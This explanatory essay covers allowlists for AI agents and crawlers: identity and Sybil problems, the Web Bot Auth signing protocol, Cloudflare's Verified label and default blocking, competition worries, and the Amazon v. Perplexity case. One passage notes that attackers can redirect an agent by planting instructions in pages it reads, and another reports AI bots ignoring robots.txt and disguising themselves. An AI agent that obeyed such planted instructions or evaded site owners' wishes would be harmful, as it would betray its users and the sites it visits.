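# Allowlisting known AI actors: security gains and market concentration

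## What an allowlist is and whom it shuts out

An allowlist is a list of approved actors, and anyone not on it is refused by default. A blocklist does the reverse, refusing only the actors on it. Older writing on computer security calls the two whitelists and blacklists, and spam filters and office laptops have long used both. In artificial intelligence, the actors are people, companies and, increasingly, AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. Allowlists now help control which automated programs may read a website, who may rent large amounts of computing power, and who may use the most capable models. The company or public body that decides who gets on a list is the list operator. Supporters argue that admitting only known actors keeps dangerous ones out, while critics answer that the known actors are mostly the big, established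 ones.

Allowlists and blocklists treat well-known actors in much the same way but differ in how they treat unknown ones. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "graylist" for things that nobody has yet established as benign or malicious. Antivirus software lets these run because it blocks only what it recognises as bad, while an application allowlist stops them until somebody has checked them.

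Suppose two engineers start a company that warns small online shops about security holes. Their AI agent reads a shop's public pages to identify its checkout software. They also want to rent chips to train a small model, and to use a developer's restricted model that is unusually good at finding flaws in code. They mean no harm but have no track record. A gang planning to rob the same shops might well start by asking for the same three things. An allowlist would keep both groups out until someone found a way to tell them apart, whereas a blocklist would let both in.

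### Why defenders refuse strangers

A blocklist works only if banned actors stay banned, but a new online identity costs very little. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) tracked for a year what sellers charged to get a fake account past a platform's text-message check. The average was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. It was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo-ID rules apply, so the price of a new identity depends partly on policy. Reliability also varied between sellers. In the study's own tests on fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

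AI developers have met the same problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and train their own models on the answers. Whenever the company banned one account, another replaced it, and one reseller network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic responded in part by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. The two engineers' start-up does security research, so it would face the stricter checks on two counts.

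Douceur (2002) formalized the problem in *The Sybil Attack*. Without a central authority to certify identities, a single actor can always pose as many, except under assumptions that Douceur calls extreme and unrealistic. Enforcing bans therefore requires someone to certify identities, which is already half of a list operator's job.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how freely replaceable identities affect honest newcomers. Players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each and two who cheat earn nothing, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2 and the partner loses 1. Some players leave each round and new ones replace them. If names are permanent and no more than half the players leave each round, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone in good standing, and cheat whoever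 broke the rule last time. If players can change names freely, the rule fails, because a cheat can collect the 2 and return under a new name as a trusted newcomer. Players could deter cheating in theory by threatening to end all cooperation after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that with many players and a small, persistent rate of mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment for a while.

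So it can be reasonable to distrust newcomers even when nearly all of them are honest, but this is still a loss because the honest ones are penalized too. An allowlist can also be harsher than the model. Newcomers in the model are penalized for a time while they earn a reputation, but two engineers whom every list operator refuses have nowhere to earn one.

Security engineers also like default refusal because its mistakes are easier to discover. A legitimate user whom an allowlist locks out will complain, and the administrator can fix the mistake, whereas an intruder whom a blocklist lets in has no reason to report it. This argument comes from settings where the person locked out can call the help desk. Sedgewick and colleagues judge application allowlists potentially far better than antivirus software at stopping unknown malware, but most practical on centrally managed machines with a steady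 workload. They also warn that an organisation needs dedicated staff to maintain them. A shop's website, by contrast, has new visitors every day, and a company, unlike a program, is harmed when it is refused.

### Knowing who someone is and knowing what they will do

People tend to conflate five separate things when they call an actor "known" or "trusted", and a system can do one of them well and another badly or not at all.

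Identification means establishing who is making a request. When the engineers' agent requests a page from the shop, it can send a name in a field called the User-Agent, but anyone can put any name there. Sites therefore tend to recognise bots by their network addresses instead, according to *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Some organisations cannot identify even their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% give an agent its own identity.

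Authentication proves a claimed identity. The engineers' agent might sign each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the shop could check the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever holds the secret key, but not whether the key-holder is honest. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group, which is standardising such proofs for bots, puts reputation and any vocabulary for describing a bot's intent out of scope.

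In vetting, a person or a procedure decides whether someone deserves trust by looking at evidence such as the engineers' company registration, past work or references. A gang with a registered company and a valid key would pass the first two stages as easily as the engineers, so most of the security that people hope for from an allowlist has to come from vetting. It is also the stage where a newcomer has the least evidence to show.

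Authorisation determines what an admitted actor may do, such as read product pages but not customer accounts, or make up to ten requests a minute. A website does not always need to identify an actor to authorise it. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website tell wanted traffic from unwanted without tying a request to a particular sender.

Monitoring is watching what the actor then does. It matters more with AI agents than with simpler software because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can behave differently on identical inputs, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it does next. An attacker can also redirect an agent by planting instructions in a page it reads, while its credentials remain valid. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same distinction for banking,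 where an identity credential covers who is acting and on what authority, and reliability is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, also separates most of these stages, with different questions on identification, authentication, authorisation and auditing. But the project it plans begins with agents inside a company's own systems and leaves for later external agents from untrusted sources, such as the engineers' agent arriving unannounced at a stranger's shop.

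### Where AI allowlists operate

Websites are the most public setting for allowlists. A shop owner may want search engines to read the shop's pages but may object to a bot that copies its prices or slows the site with too many requests. Owners have long been able to state their wishes in a robots.txt file, which bots can ignore, or to block network addresses. Newer services sort bots by proven identity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, keeps a list of "verified bots", automated clients whose operators it has authenticated and accepted.

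Computing power is the second place. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which many developers rent from compute providers such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Several proposals would have these providers apply know-your-customer checks, a practice borrowed from banking, before renting out chips at scale. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes a version in which providers keep a risk profile of each customer and alert the US government to anything suspicious, such as a customer using much more computing power than the stated project needs.

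The third place is the model itself. Some developers now reserve their most capable systems, or versions with looser safeguards, for users they have vetted, which is usually called trusted access. The best-known case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model skilled at finding software flaws. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in, which two engineers with no track record would struggle to do.

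### Two errors and who pays for them

Any list operator will make two kinds of mistake. A false admission lets in an actor who then does harm. If the gang gets the restricted model and robs the shops, the harm falls on the shops and their customers, and the operator gets some bad publicity or legal trouble. A false exclusion refuses an actor who would have done no harm. This hurts the engineers and the shops that never hear about their security holes, while the operator loses a customer it barely knew about. Because false admissions end up in the news and false exclusions mostly go unnoticed, an operator has reason to lean towards refusal even when it doesn't want to hurt anyone's business.

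The case for refusing strangers depends heavily on how much harm they could do. Suppose each harmless stranger brings a benefit *v* and each harmful one does damage *h*. If the operator cannot tell them apart, refusing them all is better than admitting them all once the harmful share exceeds *v*/(*v* + *h*). With an invented benefit of $1,000 and damage of $1 million, that threshold is about one stranger in a thousand. If the damage is only $10,000, it is one in eleven. An argument that justifies a strict list for a model that finds software flaws may therefore not justify one for reading a shop's prices. Vetting helps if it can separate harmful applicants from harmless ones, but it costs money, and applicants may bear part of that cost.

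The worry for competition is that false exclusions fall disproportionately on newcomers. A barrier to entry is a cost or requirement that newcomers must meet and that established firms either do not face or can meet more easily. A week of paperwork, for example, is a much greater burden for two people than for a company with a legal department. Nottingham records the fear that standard authentication could lead to every bot on the web having to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to launch and push some markets towards centralisation. But proof of identity can also lower a barrier. Nottingham notes that a small bot that rents its network addresses loses its reputation whenever it has to change them, and that a cryptographic identity would let it keep that reputation.

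If barriers keep enough newcomers out, a market may become more concentrated, meaning that a few firms hold most of it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains that the index approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has it all. American competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. These thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which the second Trump administration decided to keep, according to The Global Legal Post. The index counts only existing firms, so it leaves out start-ups that never opened and research that nobody could carry out.

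The question about any particular allowlist, then, is when the harm it prevents exceeds the competition and research lost to it.

### Three lists that test the definition

Suppose the shop admits only registered bots, but anyone can register for free in a minute. This looks like an allowlist because the shop refuses strangers by default, but nobody approves the registrations. A banned bot can sign up again under another name, so the shop effectively has a blocklist with a registration form. The form would start to matter if nobody could register twice. Friedman and Resnick suggest that a certifier give each person a single identifier for a given setting, unconnected to the person's real name, so that a ban lasts even though nobody learns who received it. Even free registration can turn away harmless strangers, and the site has no record of those who see the form and leave. They are missing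 from the usual defence of compulsory accounts, which the Community Data Science Collective sets out in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*. That defence is that accounts should deter vandals and hardly trouble people who already have one.

The shop could charge for a place on the list. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a cheat earns one point more per round than an honest player, so a fee of more than one point for each new name removes the profit in cheating and starting again. Newcomers can then expect to be trusted from the first day. But the fee also keeps out players who expect to gain little from taking part, even honest ones. It deters only those who would gain less than the fee from misconduct, so a gang expecting a large haul would readily pay it. A list that anyone with money can join is closer to a toll than to an allowlist, because the operator still hasn't judged anyone on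 it.

A list with secret criteria is still an allowlist, since the operator approves some applicants and refuses the rest. Some secrecy is defensible because attackers can learn from a published test what to fake. But security engineers have generally distrusted protection that depends on an attacker's ignorance, and a NIST glossary pairs default refusal with a "clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions". Secret criteria make such a process very hard to run, because refused applicants cannot tell whether the operator turned them down over a missing document or because it sells a competing product.

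## Verified bots and signed agents on the web

The online shop has to work out whose agent is visiting before a list of approved bots can help it. Websites have mostly done this with three rough methods, and since 2025 some have also used a fourth, based on cryptographic signatures.

### Names, addresses and domain lookups

The simplest way to identify a bot is to read the name in its User-Agent field, but anyone can forge that name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even honest agents have trouble with this field. Many run an ordinary browser such as Chromium and must identify themselves as that browser for pages to display properly, which leaves them no good place to give their own name.

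A bot's operator can also publish the network addresses its bot uses. An address is much harder to fake than a name because the site sends its reply there. But most small operators rent their machines. The cloud company and the operator then both list the same addresses, but little connects either list to the program currently running there, and another customer may be using the same address the next day. An operator can buy its own addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as expensive, slow and requiring specialists, and the addresses may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner.

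The third method, reverse DNS, uses the internet's directory of names and addresses. The site looks up the domain name for the caller's address, then checks that the name leads back to the same address. This works well for a search engine that runs its own machines under its own domain, although even then it identifies only the network, not the particular program. For two engineers on a rented server, the lookup may return only the cloud company's name.

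### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth identifies the sender of a request by a signature rather than by the address it came from. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general IETF standard (RFC 9421) for signing selected parts of a web request. A draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google sets out how a bot should use that standard.

The operator first generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a small file, called a key directory, on its website.

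For each request, the agent writes a short text and signs it with the secret key. The text must include the site the agent is visiting, the location of the key directory, the signature's start and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. It also includes the label "web-bot-auth", so that nobody mistakes the signature for one made for another purpose. The site rebuilds the same text from the request it received, fetches the public key and uses it to check that the signature matches the text.

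Signed requests work without any earlier relationship between the site and the bot. With shared passwords, an operator would have to make an arrangement with every site its bot visits, which is practical only among a few partners. An operator can begin signing requests without anyone's permission and needs only a website, a file and some code.

A site recognises the bot by the location of its directory, so the operator can change keys without losing the bot's history. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one.

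### One request from start to finish

Suppose the engineers publish their directory at engineers.example and their agent requests a product page from shop.example. The agent adds three fields to the request: Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature. They carry the following information, with times taken from the sample request in the draft.

| Item | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Site visited | shop.example | Ties the signature to this shop |
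| Key directory | engineers.example | Tells the shop where to find the public key |
| Created | 1700000000 | 22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023, in computer time |
| Expires | 1700011111 | 01:18:31 UTC the next morning |
| Key fingerprint | A short code computed from the public key | Picks the right key from the directory |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The result of signing everything above |

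The shop has never dealt with this agent, so it fetches the directory from engineers.example and looks for the key with the matching fingerprint. It checks that the signature, which lasts a little over three hours, has not expired. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The shop then rebuilds the signed text, using its own name as the site visited, and tests the signature against the public key. If the gang had copied the signature and sent it to a different shop, the rebuilt text would contain the other shop's name and the test would fail.

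If everything matches, the shop can log the request under engineers.example and apply whatever rule it has for that name. It also stores the key so that it doesn't have to fetch it again for the next request. In the draft's sample directory, the storage period is one day.

The engineers' website might be down when the shop tries to fetch the key. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified", as distinct from an "invalid" one, whose signature fails the test. They advise sites to treat an unverified request as one signal among several. A site that refused every unverified request would mostly hurt small operators, whose servers are more likely to fail.

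The gang could also try signing a request with its own key while naming a search engine's directory. If the shop had stored the gang's key from an earlier visit and looked keys up by fingerprint alone, it would find a valid signature and credit the request to the search engine, which would have no way to notice. The protocol therefore requires sites to look up each key together with the directory that published it.

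### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that location signed those parts of the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request, as Meunier and Major acknowledge.

The minimum signature doesn't even prove that the request is new. It covers the shop's name but not the page or the action, so anyone who gets a copy can reuse it at the same shop until it expires. A signature made for reading a product page would also work for submitting an order form. An agent can prevent this by signing the page and the action too, which the draft recommends but doesn't require. Covering the contents of a submitted form takes a further addition. Meunier and Major left it optional because most bots only read pages and the extra work would slow them all down. Encryption hides signatures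 from most outsiders, so a thief would normally need access to one end of the connection or to a service in between.

If someone steals the secret key, the operator can only delete the matching public key from its directory. Sites that have stored a copy of the public key will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

The gang can also, without stealing anything, open a directory under its own domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain after each ban. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. In terms of Friedman and Resnick's game, a signature lets an honest player keep a good reputation without stopping a cheat from starting again under a new name. The shop therefore has nearly as much reason to be wary of a signed stranger as of an unsigned one.

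The shop also can't refuse everyone who doesn't sign, because its human customers don't sign either. An allowlist for the web works only on traffic that a site already recognises as automated. A bot that imitates a person's browser well enough bypasses the list, and catching it requires a separate detection system. The IETF working group has excluded such detection from its task. Cloudflare's tool for monitoring logins has the same limit. According to the company's *Changelog*, requests from AI assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise look like ordinary traffic.

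### The person behind the agent

An AI assistant's requests can all carry the same company's signature, whichever user they are for. A website can then tell which company runs the assistant, but not which user it is acting for or whether that user wanted what it is doing. Meunier and Major advise against giving each user a separate key, because sites could use the keys to track people.

In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent works through a remote browser, and both sign the request. The browser's signature also covers the agent's, which proves that the browser forwarded a request signed by Alice's agent. It doesn't prove that Alice or her agent authorised the browser to act on their behalf. The draft leaves such delegation to a separate specification.

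In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement, Lee and Becker propose that intermediaries use an existing field called Forwarded to name the party they are acting for. They concede that this kind of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Designers of anonymous credentials hope to extend it to other users.

More recently, Cloudflare began showing some customers which account an AI assistant is acting for when it logs in or signs up. A shop can then block one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same assistant. This helps only where people have accounts, so it would not help against an agent that reads public pages. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking the question of agent identity to the IETF.

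### A draft standard with early users

Web Bot Auth is already in use, but it isn't a finished standard. The working group's charter set April 2026 as the date for sending its specifications to the IETF's approving body, but the group didn't adopt Meunier and Major's text as its own draft until 1 September, according to the IETF's log. The field that gives the directory's location has already changed structure, and some deployments still send the old version.

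The group is also due to produce a document on operating practice, covering effects on the openness of the web. A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish a machine-readable card with its identity, purpose and expected request rate. A site could compare those claims with the bot's traffic, but operators write their own cards, so a dishonest one could make false claims that look legitimate.

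In 2025, Cloudflare's post *The age of agents* introduced "signed agents" as a category separate from verified bots. To qualify, an agent had to take directions from end users rather than a single company, run on a platform that signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, and follow Cloudflare's policy. Early partners included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the payments company Block's Goose agent, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

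### Cloudflare's Verified label

Cloudflare merged the two categories on 1 July 2026, so signed agents now count as Verified. A second label records who can operate the bot. "Direct" means the bot has a single operator, as with a search engine's crawler, while "Intermediary" means it is a service that many users can control.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for the Verified label. First, the bot must identify itself honestly and consistently. It can do this with a Web Bot Auth signature, reverse DNS, or a published list of addresses together with a stable User-Agent name, so signing is optional. Second, the bot must behave acceptably, which means obeying robots.txt, keeping its request rate reasonable, and not having been caught attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes. Lee and Becker add that a bot which reproduces content in full cannot be Verified.

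Operators apply through an online form. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators* that the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. Until August 2026, staff checked each application by hand against an internal rubric, and operators had to email support to learn the status of their applications. Software now does the first review. It looks for duplicates, tests whether the User-Agent name is distinctive enough, confirms that the claimed identification method works, and passes doubtful cases to staff. Rejected operators get a reason and can correct their applications.

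The engineers could pass all three checks in their first week, but so could the gang, because none of the checks concerns conduct and a new bot has hardly any conduct to examine. Most of the protection has to come later, from noticing bad behaviour and removing the bot. Cloudflare can remove a service from its "global allowlist" if, for example, the traffic doesn't match the stated purpose, an attacker takes over the service's addresses, or the operator leaves known security holes open. How much the label protects a shop therefore depends on how quickly Cloudflare detects these problems and how much a banned operator loses by starting again.

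Lee and Becker argue that a banned operator loses a lot, because more than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare. The threat of a ban strongly deters a company with a well-known bot, but does little to deter a gang that planned to use its bot for only a week. Critics accuse Cloudflare of gatekeeping because of this reach.

The label also gives less access than it used to, when Verified bots got in by default. According to Lee and Becker, a Verified bot has been only "allowable" since July 2026, so each site's settings for that type of bot determine whether it gets in, while Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

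Cloudflare records the bots it tracks, Verified or not, in a database called BotBase, which classifies each one by what it does. Enterprise Bot Management customers can search the database in their dashboard, and Cloudflare also publishes the tracked bots in a public directory. Cloudflare's *BotBase* describes the database as a way to see bots. To block one, a customer has to write a security rule or use the AI traffic settings.

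### Search, agent and training

Those settings sort AI traffic by purpose, and since July even sites on the free plan can use them. A search bot collects pages so that a service can answer questions about them later. An agent visits a page for a particular person, usually in real time. A training crawler gathers material to build or improve a model. Site owners can allow each type, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertising. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, blocking a type blocks Verified bots of that type and some unverified ones that Cloudflare classes with them.

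Default settings matter because many site owners never change them. In July, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September new domains would, by default, admit search bots on all pages but block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertising. Lee and Becker reason that an owner who places an advertisement wants a person to see it. Existing free accounts would move to the same defaults unless their owners opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

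Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training were the hard cases. Cloudflare put one crawler each from Google, Apple and Microsoft in this group. A site owner who blocked one to keep pages out of a model might also vanish from search results. Lee and Becker called this an unfair advantage for established search companies, and thought it gave new competitors a reason to be evasive. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reported that such crawlers made up over 36% of crawler activity in June 2026. Under the July plan, the strictest setting would apply to them, so a site that blocked training would also block Googlebot. This would have put pressure on Google to split its crawler in two.

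Cloudflare dropped that part of the plan on the day it was due to start. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, describes the replacement, a setting for asking companies with combined crawlers not to use a site for training while still letting the crawlers in for search. The setting uses a robots.txt rule, so it works only if the company running the crawler follows it. Google and Apple already honour such opt-outs. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that Microsoft plans for Bing to honour the rule from early 2027. Rijo also reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% refuse search.

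Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the label "Accountable" as part of a new arrangement shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Site owners no longer have to choose between search traffic and keeping their pages out of AI models. But the three companies can keep their combined crawlers, and they gain access by making a promise about how they will use what they read. Cloudflare had taken a harder line with less forthcoming operators a few weeks earlier. In *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, Rijo (2026) reported in August that Cloudflare was blocking crawlers it considered opaque from any site that disallowed training.

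In November 2026, Cloudflare began letting site owners set a separate rule for each of the most popular personal agents. An owner can now admit a well-known assistant by name, while less popular ones are subject to the owner's general rule for agents.

The engineers' agent fits none of the three types. Cloudflare has a "Security Testing" class for bots that scan for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't offer a ready-made setting for that class on every plan. A shop owner who wanted to allow such a bot would have to know that it existed and write a rule for it.

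### An open protocol and private lists

Web Bot Auth and the Verified label are easy to confuse because Cloudflare was involved in creating both. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that anyone may use, and no company can expel an operator from it. The Verified label reflects Cloudflare's own judgement about which bots deserve access, and Cloudflare can withdraw it. By design, the protocol gives sites no way to share their opinions of a bot, so sites that want a second opinion turn to private lists. A list operator that sees traffic across many sites has far more evidence about a bot than a single site does.

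Fingerprint, which sells bot detection, also keeps a list. Its *Bot directory* sorts the bots the company can detect into "Signed", "Verified" and "Unknown". Cloudflare has merged the first two groups, so "Verified" may not mean the same thing on both lists. The directory is also more a catalogue than an allowlist, since a bot can appear in it without anyone having approved it.

The engineers could use one key and one directory at every site but would have to apply to each private list separately. If Cloudflare removed them from its list, their signatures would remain valid, so a shop that checked signatures itself could still let them in, but one that left the decision to Cloudflare might never receive their requests.

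## The power to refuse crawlers and agents

Any site owner may refuse any bot, and few people object when a single site does. Critics worry more when one company sets the default for a large part of the web, as Cloudflare does.

### The complaint against Cloudflare

Cloudflare's customers have been able to block AI crawlers with one click since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. In July 2025 the company began blocking them by default, so AI crawlers needed the site owner's permission or had to pay. Within days, Hogg and Hwang (2025) of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* that this gave one company far too much say over who reads the web.

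About a fifth of websites use Cloudflare, so a crawler it refuses could lose access to roughly that much of the web. Hogg and Hwang add that Cloudflare serves over 80% of the sites that use a reverse proxy, a service that receives a site's visitors first and can turn them away. This suggests that site owners who dislike Cloudflare's choices have few popular alternatives. They also write that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, which can't be right if only a fifth of websites use Cloudflare at all. Earlier in the same article, they give 82% as Cloudflare's share of the market for bot-detection software.

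Cloudflare alone decides which AI crawlers go on its block list. Hogg and Hwang imagine a start-up whose crawler competes with one of Cloudflare's partners, and ask whether it would "conveniently end up on the block list". They don't cite a case where this happened, but Cloudflare does have a conflict of interest. It sells Browser Rendering, a remote browser for AI agents, and included it in its first group of signed agents, alongside its rivals Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare may judge all of them scrupulously, but a rejected rival would have to rely on a competitor's assurance that the decision was fair.

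The essayist positiveblue, in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, dismissed the signed-agents programme as "vendor approval not an internet protocol". This criticism fits the "signed agent" label better than the open protocol underlying it. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that the standard solves a real problem but objects that Cloudflare's version lets the company both judge agents and control their access.

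Some of the bots at risk of being blocked have little to do with AI. *Cloudflare is on the offensive against AI bots* (2025) gives the example of Micro.blog, a blogging service that constantly checks the feeds of outside websites so that members' posts there also appear in their Micro.blog accounts. Websites publish feeds for programs to read, but a list operator that blocks unknown bots by default would have to learn about every harmless service like this one, and many are tiny.

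### Paying to crawl

Cloudflare announced the default block together with a feature called pay per crawl, then in private testing. A site owner sets a price, a crawler that hasn't paid gets a "payment required" reply instead of the page, and Cloudflare handles the money. Cloudflare says sites on its network send bots more than a billion such replies a day. These replies are refusals, and one crawler can receive many of them, so the total doesn't show how many operators pay. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes a broader tool, which the company announced in 2026, that lets customers charge chosen visitors, human or automated, for pages and datasets.

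The company that set the default block also hopes to broker paid access for the crawlers it blocks. Hogg and Hwang expect big AI companies to buy this access while start-ups and academic researchers go without.

But a posted price could also help newcomers, because the alternative is often a private contract. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) cite licensing deals between publishers and AI companies in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, including one between OpenAI and News Corp worth over $250 million. The two engineers could never negotiate such a deal. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, they could read 10,000 pages for $10. A start-up that wanted a billion pages to train a model would owe $1 million, and would compete with developers who gathered much of their material before anyone charged for it.

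In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, Ingram sees virtually no chance that AI companies will adopt such payments in large numbers, and doubts that the money would rescue most publishers anyway. If few companies pay, setting a price is mostly a way of refusing access.

### Why site owners want the block

The simplest reply to the gatekeeping complaint is that site owners make the final decision, because they can change the default, admit a crawler by name or leave Cloudflare. This reply is stronger against the charge that Cloudflare controls the web than against the worry about defaults, since many owners never look at their settings.

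Site owners also have good reasons to want help. Pattison and colleagues favour wide access for agents, yet they report that early AI bots such as PerplexityBot ignored robots.txt and disguised themselves, and that many sites then saw their traffic jump. At the 2025 peak, crawlers gathering training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users, according to an estimate based on Cloudflare's network. Pattison and colleagues also heard from platforms that an agent answering one question may produce 20 times the traffic of a person, and they cite a news report that OpenAI's bot overwhelmed the website of a seven-person company. A company that small is about as vulnerable as the two engineers, and a default block protects it without anyone there having to learn how to block bots.

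Hogg and Hwang accept that these costs are real. They would rather extend robots.txt so that an owner could, for instance, permit search but refuse training, with the same rules for every crawler. But their plan would still rely on crawlers choosing to obey, and many AI crawlers have ignored the existing robots.txt. They suggest that future laws might help enforce the rules.

Cloudflare's other defence is that the signing protocol is open. Cloudflare has proposed a format for registries of bots' keys, which anyone could write and any site could import, and hopes this will encourage independent curators. If several appeared, a bot that one rejected might still be admitted by sites that use another's registry. But a new curator would start with far less evidence than Cloudflare has.

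Critics of blocking can have money at stake too. Bright Data sells web-scraping services, so it gains when sites find it harder to refuse bots. It has fought Meta over scraping in a US court, which in 2024 allowed it for pages that anyone can see without logging in.

### Googlebot's advantage

A site owner who refuses a new company's crawler loses almost nothing, because the company hasn't sent her any customers yet, but refusing Googlebot puts her search traffic at risk. If 400 of a shop's 1,000 daily visitors arrive through Google, an owner who wants to keep her pages out of AI models has to weigh that against losing 40% of her visitors. For years, this let Google collect material from owners who would have refused the same request from anyone else. Search Engine Journal describes publishers moving towards refusing bots by default and risking their search traffic each time.

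Far more of Cloudflare's sites refuse training than refuse search, which fits this account, although the figures group refusals by purpose rather than by the operator's size. A company with a large search business benefits when sites allow search, even if it also trains models.

Cloudflare's abandoned plan to block combined crawlers would have removed the advantage. Under the arrangement that replaced it, a start-up that only trains models is blocked, while Google, Apple and Microsoft receive only a request. Not every newcomer is at a disadvantage, because a new crawler that only does search falls under the search rule, which most site owners leave set to allow crawling.

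In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal designation that lets the regulator impose rules of conduct on the company. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI summaries without losing their place in ordinary search results. This rule would also protect sites that have never used Cloudflare. A regulator could enforce it, whereas Cloudflare's new setting depends on the crawler's operator keeping a promise. The rule would not directly help rival crawlers that site owners refuse.

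### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike a crawler, which works for the company that runs it, an agent may be working for someone who already has an account with the site. The site may still refuse it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent name that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

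Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reported Amazon's argument that trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case proceeds. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought a user's permission to enter their account was not enough without Amazon's permission as well. Eight days later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold. Perplexity argued there that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote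 its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were among those who filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

The appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August, basing its reasoning on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do next. On the court's account, only the user's browser ever contacts Amazon. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. They therefore treated the user as the one accessing Amazon and the assistant as her tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the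 law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes them as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

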